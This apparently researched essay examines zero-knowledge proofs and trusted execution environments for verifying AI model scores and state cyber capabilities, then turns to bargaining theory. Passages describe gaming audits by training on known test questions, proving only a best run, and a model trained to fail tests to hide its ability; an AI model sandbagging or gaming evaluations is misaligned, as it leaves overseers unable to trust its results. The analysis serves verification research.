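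Proof systems work in a finite field, where arithmetic uses whole numbers and wraps round at a prime. The prover therefore multiplies the weights by 10 to get 2, −1, −3 and 1, and the outputs become 1 and −4. If the arithmetic wraps round at 101, −4 becomes 97. Real systems use primes with about 77 digits, so the numbers in the model never come near the limit. Most real weights don't turn into whole numbers this neatly, so the prover rounds them. The proof then applies to a rounded copy of the model, which may score slightly differently from the original.

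The prover commits to the weights and the outputs. The verifier then picks a random number r, and the prover must show that the first output plus r times the second is correct. With r = 7, the outputs combine to 1 + 7 × (−4) = −27. The weights combine in the same way to 2 + 7 × (−3) = −19 for the first input and −1 + 7 × 1 = 6 for the second. Applying these combined weights to the inputs, 3 and 5, also gives 3 × (−19) + 5 × 6 = −27. If the prover had committed to wrong outputs, the two results would match for at most one value of r.

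In a real layer, that last sum would have thousands of terms, and the verifier doesn't know the weights. The sumcheck protocol, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use for most of their proof, reduces the whole sum to a single random point:

1. The prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The inputs 3 and 5 are the values of 3 + 2t at t = 0 and t = 1, and the combined weights −19 and 6 are the values of −19 + 25t.
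2. It multiplies the two lines and sends the result, −57 + 37t + 50t².
3. The verifier checks that the values at t = 0 and t = 1, which are −57 and 30, add up to −27.
4. The verifier picks a random t, such as 4, where the formula gives 891.
5. The two lines should therefore multiply to 891 at t = 4. The verifier knows the inputs, so it can work out that the first line gives 11. The prover shows that the second gives 81, using a type of commitment that can prove one such value without revealing the rest.

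A sum of a million terms takes only 20 such rounds. But the exchange still leaks information, because the verifier could divide −57 by 3 and learn that the first combined weight is −19. The prover therefore adds random masks, as in the Schnorr protocol.

In a network with many layers, the verifier doesn't know the inputs to most layers, because they are the outputs of earlier ones. The parties therefore start at the last layer and work backwards. Checking each layer leaves a claim about the output of the layer before it, which they check next. They continue until they reach the test questions, which the verifier can see.

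ReLU doesn't fit this method because it can't be written as a few additions and multiplications. The parties instead use a public table that lists every possible input with its correct output. The prover shows that each input-output pair it used, such as −4 and 0, appears in the table, without revealing which row. The verifier has to compute the table itself, because a prover that chose the table could change what the layer does.

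Language models also use exponentials, which would need an enormous single table. Liang and colleagues instead split each number into parts and use a small table for each part. To find e^(−2.3), for example, the prover can look up e^(−2) and e^(−0.3) and multiply them.

### From answers to a score

To prove a score, the prover adds a step that compares the model's answers with the correct ones and counts the matches. The complete statement might be that the prover holds weights matching a specific commitment, and that a model of a specific design with those weights gets at least 80 of these 100 questions right.

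*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to publish such a result. The developer can release a separate proof for each answer. Others can then calculate any score they like and may notice weaknesses that an average hides, such as face recognition that works best on white men, but competitors can use the answers to train a copy of the model. Or the developer can prove only the total, which hides the answers but takes more computation. The verifier must then also check the program that does the scoring. Trail of Bits used mistakes in such a program to forge a proof that beat Google's.

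Neither method hides the model's design. In Liang and colleagues' system, the verifier knows the complete design, including the number and size of the layers. In South and colleagues' system, the proof reveals the general type of model. This doesn't matter to a developer that uses a published design, but it does to one whose lead may come mainly from a new design. South and colleagues suggest that future systems could hide some details, such as the number of layers, but that the proofs would be larger.

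### Larger models and faster proofs

The first system of this kind, SafetyNets, appeared in 2017. It proved that a cloud company had run a network correctly but didn't hide the weights, because the customer had supplied them. By 2021 another system, zkCNN, could hide the 15 million weights of an image-recognition network. South and colleagues gave the first complete demonstration of proofs about test results that work for almost any type of model, including a small language model.

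Also in 2024, zkLLM extended proofs to language models with up to 13 billion parameters, which are mostly weights. According to Peng and colleagues, a proof took less than 15 minutes to produce and less than three seconds to check. In 2025 zkGPT offered proofs for language models that, like Google's proof, need no live verifier. The systems differ widely in speed and proof size:

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
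|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN (2021) | Image recognition, 15 million parameters | 88 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 341 KB |
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | 61 minutes | 19 seconds | 28 KB |
| Lu (2024) | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 4.8 minutes | 63 seconds | 4.5 GB |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Four language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 17 to 20 MB |

The times are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different computers and inputs. The zkLLMPoT figures, from October 2026, are for a text of 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which would take about half an hour at that size.

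Liang and colleagues timed each type of operation separately, using made-up numbers, and added up the times. They didn't produce a complete proof, and a complete system may be slower. They focus on the loss, a score for how well a model predicts the next token. The verifier can choose a different score, and would need to when checking a claim about an ability, since a low loss doesn't show that a model can break into a port's computers.

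Proofs are still slow for much larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and tested some of its components on a workstation. One matrix multiplication, for a text of 24 tokens, took 57 hours to prove, and the attention part of each layer alone contains 11 matrix multiplications. About 95% of that time went on processing the weights, which the prover doesn't have to repeat, so a second run would take about two and a half hours. Wang expects a version that runs on graphics chips to be several orders of magnitude faster.

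Proofs about training take even longer to generate. Liang and colleagues cite a system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Proving a finished model's test score is much faster, because the time doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model.

### Ten million tokens

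An AI agent working on a long task may process millions of tokens. If a proof took 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, proving a task of 10 million tokens would take about 47 years. Zero-knowledge proofs would then be too slow to show what an agent can do on long tasks.

Proving would take much less computing time at the speed Liang and colleagues report. For their largest model, one proof covers all 512 tokens and takes 131 seconds, or about a quarter of a second per token. At that rate, 10 million tokens would take about 30 days on one chip. The prover can wait until the model has finished and then prove many pieces at the same time, so a state with a large data centre could easily do the work in about 43 minutes on 1,000 chips.

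But these figures are for a model that reads the text in separate pieces of 512 tokens, and an agent usually has to work with far more text at once. A language model compares each token with the earlier ones, so a text 100 times as long requires about 10,000 times as many comparisons. In the four smaller models, one step of this comparison already takes 56% to 64% of the proving time. A proof for an agent working with long texts would therefore take much more than 30 days on one chip. The most capable models are probably also much larger than 13 billion parameters, which would add to the time.

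The parties can avoid most of this work by checking random samples. The prover first commits to everything the model read and wrote, and the verifier then chooses which pieces the prover must prove. If 1% of the pieces didn't come from the model, a check of 299 random pieces finds at least one of them 95% of the time. Proving those 299 pieces would take about 11 hours on one chip at Liang and colleagues' speed. Even at 150 seconds per token, proving 299 random tokens would take about 12 and a half hours.

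Random checks work well for a test with many questions. A prover that wants to raise its score from 70% to 80% has to fake a tenth of the answers, and checking 29 answers detects this 95% of the time. A single achievement is harder to check this way because the faked part can be very small. If a human expert supplied the one idea that made an attack possible, that idea might take up only one of the 19,500 pieces in a task of 10 million tokens, and checking 299 pieces would find it only 1.5% of the time.

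South and colleagues also suggest giving the answers immediately and the proofs later. This would suit a timed challenge, where only the commitment to the answers has to meet the deadline.

### Passing the audit and failing everyone else

A correct proof of a score can still be misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) shows how a developer that knows the test questions in advance can pass an audit with a model that is useless or harmful in practice.

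The main example is an insurance company that wants to reject as many claims as possible. An auditor will approve the company's model only if the model decides at least 95% of a set of test cases correctly. The company uses a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases using a series of questions. Suppose one test case is a valid claim from a 40-year-old with an income of 50,000. The company puts this case in its training data with the correct answer, then adds cases with slightly different ages or incomes and labels them all as invalid. It does the same for every other test case. A tree that fits this data perfectly gets all the test cases right and rejects everyone else, apart from people almost identical to someone in the test.

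Luck and colleagues tried several versions of this attack on six public datasets and produced models that scored over 99% on the audit but under 30% on new cases from the same source. In another version, a model treated men and women almost equally in the audit, but its decisions on new cases depended almost entirely on sex.

Requiring the company to prove that it followed the training procedure wouldn't help, because it did follow the procedure and only its choice of data was misleading. Testing whether the training data resembles the audit data wouldn't help either, because the company can add extra copies of the test cases until the averages match.

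The evidence is strongest for decision trees, where Luck and colleagues proved mathematically that the attack works. A neural network they trained on employment data scored 69.8% on new data and 88.8% in the audit, which would still have failed an audit that required 95%. But the developer of a large language model could simply train it on the answers.

As with Trail of Bits' forged proof, the cryptography works as intended, but people infer more from the result than it proves. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the designers suggested using public test data or didn't specify when the developer would see the test data.

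The repair is to change the order of events. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then draws new questions at random, and the developer proves the score on those. Liang and colleagues' protocol uses the same order. Luck and colleagues also calculate how many questions the auditor needs. The chance that the score on n random questions differs from the model's true success rate by δ or more is at most

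2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 questions and δ equal to 2 percentage points, this probability is less than one in a thousand. Suppose the auditor wants to approve models with an error rate of at most 5%. It can accept an error rate of up to 7% on the test, so that a good model almost never fails by bad luck, and conclude that any model that passes has a true error rate of at most 9%. Halving δ to 1 percentage point would require 40,000 questions.

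The auditor can't reuse the questions, because the developer has now seen them. An insurance regulator can collect 10,000 new cases every year, but hard problems with unpublished solutions are scarce, so tests of advanced abilities will usually have to be much smaller and less precise.

Luck and colleagues found no practical fix for privacy proofs, which are meant to show that a developer trained a model in a way that limits how much it reveals about any one person. A developer can undermine this protection by including the same person's record many times in the training data. An auditor can't prevent this by choosing new questions, because they don't change the data the model was trained on.

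### Tools, helpers and other models

Even with new questions, the proof covers only the calculation from the model's input to its output. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent when developers give it tools, memory and a program that lets it work in a loop. If a model searches a database, the proof shows that the model sent the query and used the result, but not whether the result came from the database or from, say, a group of human experts.

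The prover could run tools that are ordinary programs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which would extend the proof to cover them. This wouldn't work for a tool that contacts the outside world, such as a web search. The verifier could forbid such tools, but the test would then measure a weaker system than the one the prover uses.

A prover can also inflate the score by running the same model a thousand times and proving only the best run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The parties can prevent this by deriving the random choices from a number that the verifier supplies after the prover has committed to the model.

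The prover may also use a different model after the test. South and colleagues propose that customers keep the commitment from the audit and sometimes demand a proof that an answer came from the same weights. An insurer's customers could do this because they receive the model's decisions, but a state under threat can't, since an attacker won't supply a proof with each attack. The test still shows that the attacker has a model with a certain score, which may be enough if the state only needs to know what the attacker could do.

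A score also doesn't establish how the model will behave outside the test. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers can formally verify that a simple rule-based program always meets its specification, but can't yet do this for a 13-billion-parameter language model. Proofs like zkLLM's show only what such a model did with particular inputs.

### Trusting a chip instead

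A developer can convince others of a test score with much less computation by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs programs privately. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains that the chip encrypts the memory the program uses, so even the computer's operator can't read it. The chip also hashes the program and data it loads, then uses a secret key, which the manufacturer vouches for, to sign a report containing the hash.

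Bicakci describes earlier work on attestable audits, in which an auditor runs safety tests inside such an environment. Outsiders can then check which model took which test and that nobody changed the result. For two parties that distrust each other, an audit could work as follows:

1. The parties agree on a test program and inspect it.
2. The developer loads the program and the model's weights into the sealed part of the chip.
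3. The auditor sends a random number and a set of encrypted questions that only the sealed program can read.
4. The program runs the model on the questions and calculates the score.
5. The chip signs the score, the random number and the hashes of the program and weights.
6. The auditor checks the signature and the hashes. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.

The model runs at close to its normal speed, so the parties can test large models on long tasks. They can also put the agent's tools inside the sealed environment if the tools fit in its memory. The developer never sees the questions, so the auditor can reuse them, which it can't do with the repair that Luck and colleagues propose. Bicakci, writing in April 2026, thought zero-knowledge proofs required too much computation for routine use with models of tens of billions of parameters, whereas Microsoft already offered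 a service that runs language models in sealed environments.

But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. If the manufacturer kept copies of the secret keys or gave them to its government, whoever held them could sign any score. Peng and colleagues also warn of design flaws and of side-channel attacks, which work out a chip's secrets from clues such as its timing or power use. Cloud customers mostly worry about a dishonest operator or a hacker, but in a test between states, the prover might keep the chip in its own laboratory and have months to extract the key.

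The prover has to trust the chip too, because a hidden circuit could leak the weights. The prover can reduce this risk by keeping the chip in a sealed room and letting only the short signed report leave. The verifier has no similar protection against a forged report, much like a warhead inspector who has to rely on an information barrier that the host may have rigged.

If the United States and China tested each other's models, for example, each might refuse to trust chips made by the other. They could run the same test on an American chip and a Chinese one and require both to report the same score. Someone would then have to compromise both chips to fake the result, but a leak from either would expose the weights. They could also use a trusted chip for the whole test and zero-knowledge proofs for a few randomly chosen answers. A prover that had extracted the chip's key could still sign a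 false score, but it would risk having to prove an answer its model never gave.

In September 2026 Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models after training. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the twenty and agreed on five. Ansari was mainly concerned with states and companies that want to evade rules about AI, but a state that wants to intimidate a rival can use the same skills to forge a chip's report and make its model look better than it is.

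## Which claims about power can be put in a form that a proof can check?

Even a genuine test score doesn't tell a rival what a state could do to it. The rival wants to know whether the state can read its messages, close its ports or find its submarines. Cryptography can help only if someone can turn that claim into a statement that a procedure can check. A claim is suitable if it meets four requirements:

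- Fresh problems: the verifier can draw new problems of the claimed kind, so the prover can't have prepared the answers.
- Checkable answers: someone who lacks the ability can tell right answers from wrong ones.
- Safe answers: the answers don't disclose the prover's method or the target's weak point.
- Realistic test: passing the test requires much the same thing as carrying out the threat.

The ability to break a cipher meets all four conditions if the attack is fast enough to run. Yung's protocol satisfies the first three, and the fourth is met because the test keys are of the same kind as the rival's real ones. The prover has to name the cipher, but a country needs years to replace a cipher everywhere, while the owner of a faulty program may need only a day to patch it.

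### Proving that a program has a flaw

Much of the research on proving that software has flaws comes from SIEVE, a programme of the US military's research funding agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Galois seeks to advance trusted computing and cryptography technologies using zero-knowledge proofs* (2020) described SIEVE as a way to verify military capabilities without revealing sensitive details, and reported a $12.6 million contract for the company Galois. The best-known results concern ways to attack software.

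Josh Baron, who managed SIEVE, explained to SC Media that researchers describe the software as a circuit that outputs one if its input is a useful exploit and zero otherwise. The prover then proves that it has an input that produces a one, without showing the input.

Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, did this for the MSP430, a small processor for devices such as smart locks. The program is public and the exploit is secret:

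1. The prover runs the program on the secret input and records every step, including each time the program reads or writes memory.
2. It proves that each step follows from the one before under the processor's rules.
3. It sorts the memory records by address and then by time, and proves that every read returns the last value written to that address.
4. It proves that the sorted and unsorted records contain the same entries.
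5. It proves that the processor reached a state that should have been impossible.

Sorting saves a lot of work because the proof only has to compare neighbouring records, instead of covering the whole memory at every step. For example, if the program writes 7 to address 20 at step 3, replaces it with 9 at step 8 and reads the address at step 12, these three records are next to each other in the sorted list.

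The parties must agree on what counts as impossible. The verifier could pick an address and ask the prover to make the processor jump to it, since someone who can do that can probably run any code they like. Or the prover could show that the program switched on the device's microphone or gained administrator rights. Green and colleagues warn that a proof of a badly chosen statement can be valid but meaningless. For example, someone might prove that a port's scheduling program can crash, but the crash is not much of a threat if the program restarts within a second.

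In an early demonstration, researchers from Trail of Bits locked a smart lock, discarded the key, opened the lock with an exploit, and proved that this was possible without showing how. According to DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021), the team's statements ranged from 86 MB to 1.1 GB and took between 23 and 256 seconds to verify.

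By 2023 Green and colleagues could prove 216 instructions per second, with each instruction adding 119 KB to the proof. An exploit that runs for 100,000 instructions would therefore take about eight minutes to prove, and the proof would be about 12 GB. That is practical for an exploit against a simple device such as a lock, but a laptop can execute 3 billion instructions in a second, and proving that many at the same speed would take more than five months. The team tested its system on practice hacking challenges, whose designers had planted the flaws.

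### Three old flaws

*Cheesecloth* (2023) describes a system from Galois that turns larger programs, written in common languages, into statements for a zero-knowledge proof. The team used it to prove that three flaws existed, all of which the programs' developers had already fixed. Two were memory errors, one in GRIT, which converts images for the Game Boy Advance, and the other in the video tool FFmpeg.

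The third was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. An attacker sends a short message but overstates its length, and the server fills the rest of its reply with whatever is next in its memory, which may include passwords. The server doesn't crash, so the prover has to show instead that secret data got out. *Cheesecloth* does this by labelling data as secret and following the labels until they reach the program's output.

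The proofs became about ten times faster during the programme, according to Galois' *SIEVE*:

| Flaw | Galois' first listed time | *Cheesecloth* (2023) | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 17 minutes (October 2020) | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 1 minute 33 seconds |
| FFmpeg | 1 hour 47 minutes (April 2021) | 1 hour 22 minutes | 10 minutes 29 seconds |
| OpenSSL | 2 days 23 hours (April 2022) | 36 hours 45 minutes | 7 hours 45 minutes |

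A state that had spent months finding a flaw would accept even the slowest of these times. But some attacks take far too many steps to replay. To prove that an attacker can overload a program, the prover might have to cover 10 trillion processor cycles, which James Parker of Galois said would take tens or even hundreds of years. Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* (2024) describes a way around this called symbolic execution, which works with formulas instead of particular values. For example, if a loop adds 3 to a number x a trillion times, the prover can show that n passes give x + 3n instead of going through them one by one.

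The three proofs showed that the method is feasible, but no software owner had to decide whether to act on one.

### From the proof to the port

A proof about a program only partly meets the requirement that a test be realistic. *Cheesecloth* starts from a program's source code, whereas Green and colleagues use the compiled program that runs on the device. Their approach gives better evidence that an exploit will work in practice, but neither proof covers the firewalls and staff that protect a real port.

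Some attacks also don't fit a model in which the processor always behaves as specified. Green and colleagues exclude Row Hammer, which changes data by disturbing neighbouring memory cells, and Spectre, which exploits the way processors work ahead to save time.

A lucky run can also mislead the verifier. Many systems load programs at random addresses to make attacks harder. If an exploit works with only one of 256 possible layouts, a prover working alone can keep trying until it gets that layout, and then publish the proof. A live verifier can prevent this by choosing the layout.

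Proofs about programs that run on a blockchain come closest to a realistic test. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that the proof system can use exactly the same rules as the live blockchain. A prover can show that a secret series of transactions would empty an account, and the same series would work on the live blockchain if nothing relevant has changed in the meantime.

The verifier also has to trust the software that produces and checks the proofs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) points out that a zero-knowledge virtual machine proves what the compiled program did. If the compiler made a mistake, a valid proof can describe a program that nobody meant to write. In September 2026 the payment system Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal. Its developers had written their own part correctly, but the proof system it relied on had a bug.

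### Telling the owner where to look

The requirement for safe answers causes the most trouble. A proof can hide the exploit perfectly, but the statement names the program, and the program's owner can then search it for flaws. The statement usually reveals more than the name. Green and colleagues publish the number of processor steps the exploit takes, which could help the owner rule out some explanations. A prover can hide the exact number by adding idle steps, but this makes the proof larger. *Cheesecloth* reveals some information about which parts of the program ran to make the proof faster.

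If the port's software isn't public, even identifying the right version is revealing, because it tells the rival that someone has obtained a copy.

AI has made such hints much more useful. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, relays an account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion, a website was receiving probes for the flaw. A fix shows exactly what was wrong, so this case alone is weak evidence about vaguer hints. But Madhavapeddy also found that AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). A proof that names the program and the type of flaw gives the owner about as much information.

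The search doesn't require much skill either. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. It took six hours. Flaws in heavily examined software are harder to find, but an owner who has seen a proof knows that a flaw exists and can justify spending more on the search.

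The owner may be able to counter the threat without finding the flaw. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) gives the example of a threat against a dam's flood gates, which the target could counter by disconnecting the gates from the internet. A proof keeps more of its force if the owner can neither repair the program nor do without it. Green and colleagues mention devices whose software nobody can update, and a port may rely on old equipment of this kind.

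*Cheesecloth* raises the possibility of a vaguer proof, showing that one of many pieces of code has a flaw but not which one. Suppose the state lists 50 programs that the rival's ports use. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so the rival could search all 50 in the same way for less than $1 million, which is a small sum compared with the cost of closed ports.

The claim is now much weaker, because the flaw could be in any program on the list, whether it runs the cranes or prints visitors' passes. A cautious rival has to consider both possibilities, while a sceptical one will assume the flaw is in the program that prints passes. If any program on the list has a flaw that is already public, the state can produce the proof without having discovered anything. The proof therefore establishes no more than a proof about the least important and most easily broken program on the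 list.

A blackmailer has to be believed, and a proof that they know of a flaw makes their threat more credible. Green and colleagues wrote that their methods don't meaningfully increase a hacker's power to blackmail people, but their reason, that the methods don't make flaws easier to find or exploit, leaves out this effect. A better reason to doubt that a proof helps a blackmailer is that a victim who believes it may find the flaw before the deadline.

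A proof that the state has an exploit also fails the requirement of fresh problems, because it doesn't show that the state could find another. Showing that would require a challenge test.

### From forecasts to economic growth

Other claims fail for different reasons:

| Claim | Fresh problems | Checkable answers | Safe answers | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a cipher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
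| Exploiting a named program | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Forecasting events | Yes | Yes, after the event | Usually | Partly |
| Designing a material or weapon | Yes | Yes | Only if the prover keeps the object | Partly |
| Tracking submarines | Yes | Yes, by their owner | No | Yes |
| Intercepting missiles | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Faster research or growth | Hardly | Partly | Partly | No |

A state that claims to predict events unusually well can seal its predictions and open them later. The rival should write the questions and require a sealed answer to each, because otherwise the state could open only its successes. Suppose the state gets 45 out of 50 yes-or-no questions right. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time would do that well only about once in 1,400 attempts. This assumes that the questions are independent, but a single war or election can decide many of them at once.

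Correct forecasts rarely reveal the method, but an accurate prediction of the rival's own plans might make the rival look for a spy. The test is good evidence of forecasting skill on the kinds of question the rival asked. Success with elections and oil prices doesn't show that the state can predict secret decisions in a crisis, which would be more useful for coercion.

For a new material, the rival could ask for certain properties, such as strength at a given temperature in an alloy, and set a deadline. The rival could test a sample without knowing how to make one, but its laboratory could also work out what the sample contains. If the state keeps the sample and lets inspectors watch the test, the inspectors have to trust the state's equipment, as in a warhead inspection. A state could similarly explode a new weapon to show how powerful it is without handing over the design.

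Designs that exist as computer files are easier to protect. Galois and General Electric demonstrated a way to prove specific properties of a hardware design without revealing the design. Such a proof doesn't establish that a factory can build the part, or that the part will work as the computer model predicts.

A state that can track a rival's submarines could convince the rival of this with very few answers. The rival picks a moment, and the state says where one of the submarines was. If the submarine could have been anywhere in a million square kilometres, a random guess has about a 0.13% chance of being within 20 km of its true position, and the chance of two correct guesses is less than two in a million. But the rival can check what each submarine was doing at the time and may discover what made it detectable.

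The two states could instead compare positions with secure computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. They might learn only how many positions matched. Even from that number, the rival would learn that its submarines aren't hidden, and it could start making them quieter, as the Soviet Union did. Hiding the detection method can only delay this response, because the rival is reacting to the fact that its submarines can be found.

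Missile defence has the opposite problem. The United States regularly publicises successful interceptions, as Neuman and Poznansky note, and anyone with good enough sensors can see whether an interceptor hit its target. But the defender chooses the target and time of a test, whereas an attacker may launch many missiles without warning and surround them with decoys. The rival could make the test more realistic by supplying its own missiles and decoys, but that would reveal how they work.

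If a missile defence hits its target in ten out of ten tests, this shows, at 95% confidence, only that its success rate under those conditions is above about 74%. A defence that stops 90% of missiles would still let through about ten in an attack of a hundred. A rival with hundreds of missiles therefore has little reason to give in, though interception tests can worry one with only a handful.

The claim that AI has made a whole country's research faster is the hardest to test. To measure the gain, the verifier would need to know how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI, which no single answer can show. The state can publish discoveries or solve set problems before a deadline, which shows speed in those fields. A rival can see some economic growth from outside without cryptography, for example in new factories and trade. But a state that threatens to outgrow its rival is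 making a claim about the next ten years, which the rival can't check in advance.

### At least this much, but perhaps more

All of these demonstrations set a lower limit on ability. If a state solves 12 hard problems out of 30, it could solve at least those 12, but it may have failed the others on purpose or kept a better system at home. The difference between lower and upper limits is easiest to see in symbols. Let S be the set of all the systems a state has, and a(s) the ability of system s:

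- Lower limit L: some s in S has a(s) ≥ L.
- Upper limit U: every s in S has a(s) ≤ U.

A state needs only one good system to prove the lower limit. To prove the upper limit, it would have to test every system it has, and the verifier would have to know that none was missing. Proofs of knowledge can likewise show that a machine has a secret but not that it lacks one, because a machine that doesn't answer the verifier's questions may have been programmed not to.

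A state can prove an upper limit for a system that both parties have defined completely. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Shea, Smith and Snyder (2026) discuss how operators of critical infrastructure could prove that a specific flaw is or isn't present in their own systems. An AI developer could commit to a model and prove that it got no more than 30 of 100 questions right. But the operator might leave a computer off the list of systems the proof covers, and the developer might have trained the model to fail or might have a second, more capable model.

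This matters less to a state making a threat. To get the blockade lifted, it has to convince the rival that it can do at least enough damage to make giving in worthwhile, and the threat is stronger if the rival fears it could do more. Neuman and Poznansky suggest that a state could privately reveal one flaw to its target, which could then be reasonably sure that the remaining ones are at least as damaging, though it wouldn't know the maximum. That inference is weaker than they suggest, because a desperate state might reveal its best flaw or its only one, so the target can be certain only that the state had the flaw it revealed.

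A state that promises restraint has to prove an upper limit on what it can do. Suppose the rival offers to lift the blockade if the state gives up its ability to close the ports. The state can hand over 12 exploits, and the rival can check that they are real and repair the flaws, but no proof can show that there isn't a thirteenth. The same applies to a state that promises not to build AI systems above a certain level. It can let others test the system it declares, but it also has to convince them that it has no other.

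A rival can get some assurance about a capability by counting something hard to hide that the capability depends on. This works better for large data centres, which need buildings and a lot of electricity, than for exploits, which fit on a memory stick. But limiting a state's computers only loosely limits what its AI can do, because better software can do more with the same chips.

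## Would a proof that convinces a rival also make a threat work?

A rival that believes a proof has a reason to make concessions, but it may instead repair its defences, treat the threat as a bluff or attack first. Much of the political science on such choices builds on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon asked why sensible governments fight at all, since war harms both sides and both would gain by agreeing in advance on a settlement that reflects what the war would probably decide.

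In Fearon's example, two states divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

The two states could avoid this mistake by sharing what they know about their forces. Fearon argues that they often don't because each has reasons to misrepresent its private information. A weak state would claim to be strong if the claim brought it better terms, so rivals learn nothing from such claims. A strong state may hide its strength because disclosure would help the rival prepare.

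Japan had both problems before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies than Russia did and had repeatedly offered a compromise, but Russia saw no need to accept one. Russia would have had no reason to believe a boast about Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have stopped the plan from working.

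A cryptographic proof is meant to solve both problems, although nobody knows how to express the quality of an army in a form that a proof can check. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes an ideal solution in a thought experiment. Each country's general inspects the other's forces, the two agree on terms that reflect the likely result of a war, and both forget what they saw. A zero-knowledge proof achieves part of this because it hides the method from the rival, but the rival will still remember that the capability exists.

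### When states reveal secret capabilities

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) develops the pair's earlier work on clandestine capabilities into a theory of when states reveal them. Long explained the theory in a 2021 International Security podcast, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. The decision depends mainly on whether the state has other ways to do the same thing and how easily the rival can respond. A state should conceal a unique capability that the rival can easily counter. It can safely reveal one that it could replace and that the rival would struggle to counter. Other cases are harder to judge.

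Two cases from the 1980s fit the theory. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting the Soviet military's command systems. Green and Long think it stayed secret because the Soviet Union could have repaired the weakness fairly easily. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released recordings of Soviet air defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The release revealed that the United States could listen in, but it had other sources, and changing Soviet radio procedures would have been expensive.

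The main evidence comes from the hunt for Soviet missile submarines, which the United States kept secret in the 1960s until a spy ring exposed it. Tracking the submarines gave the United States a warning of war that it could hardly get any other way. The Soviet Union responded with longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay close to home, where its own forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to track them and believed that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter ones. American admirals then spoke openly about the ability, including to Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to convince the Soviets that the problem was too hard to overcome.

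Long considers the disclosures of the 1980s fairly effective. But the case involves only two countries and one kind of weapon. Another possible explanation for the change is that the spies had already told the Soviet Union its submarines were vulnerable, so the United States had less to hide. The CSIS Futures Lab warns more generally, in a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), that the historical record is uneven because most states conceal or exaggerate their power.

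Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, found the theory compelling but objected that a state can reveal part of a capability and conceal the rest. A navy, for example, can show that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical data secret. Green and Long had made a similar point about stealth aircraft in 2017. Holmes added that secrecy also has a military drawback, because crews can't practise realistically with a weapon that nobody may see. In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), two other scholars pointed to the risk that military technology will spread to other countries, and Green and Long replied.

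A cryptographic proof could change one factor in the theory by hiding the method, which makes it harder for the rival to respond. An AI system that keeps finding new flaws could change the other by making each flaw easier to replace. The theory therefore suggests that a state with such a system should be more willing to reveal some of what it can do.

Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, lists similar criteria in War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure*, but he includes code-breaking among the capabilities that states protect most carefully because rivals can counter them quickly. Code-breaking is also the capability best suited to a cryptographic proof, partly because a widely used cipher takes years to replace. But if the cipher protects only a single military network, the rival may be able to switch to another system within days.

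### A bargaining example

In a hypothetical example, two states dispute a territory, and the threatener demands a share of it. The target thinks the threatener would win a war with probability 0.5, but the true probability is 0.8 because the threatener has a secret capability. Fighting would cause the target losses equivalent to 0.05 of the territory.

If the target fights, it expects to keep half the territory and pay 0.05, which leaves it with 0.45. It therefore prefers to concede any share up to 0.55. In general, a target that thinks it would lose with probability p, and for which fighting costs c, concedes up to p + c. Disclosure changes p in two ways, by correcting the target's belief and by helping it to prepare:

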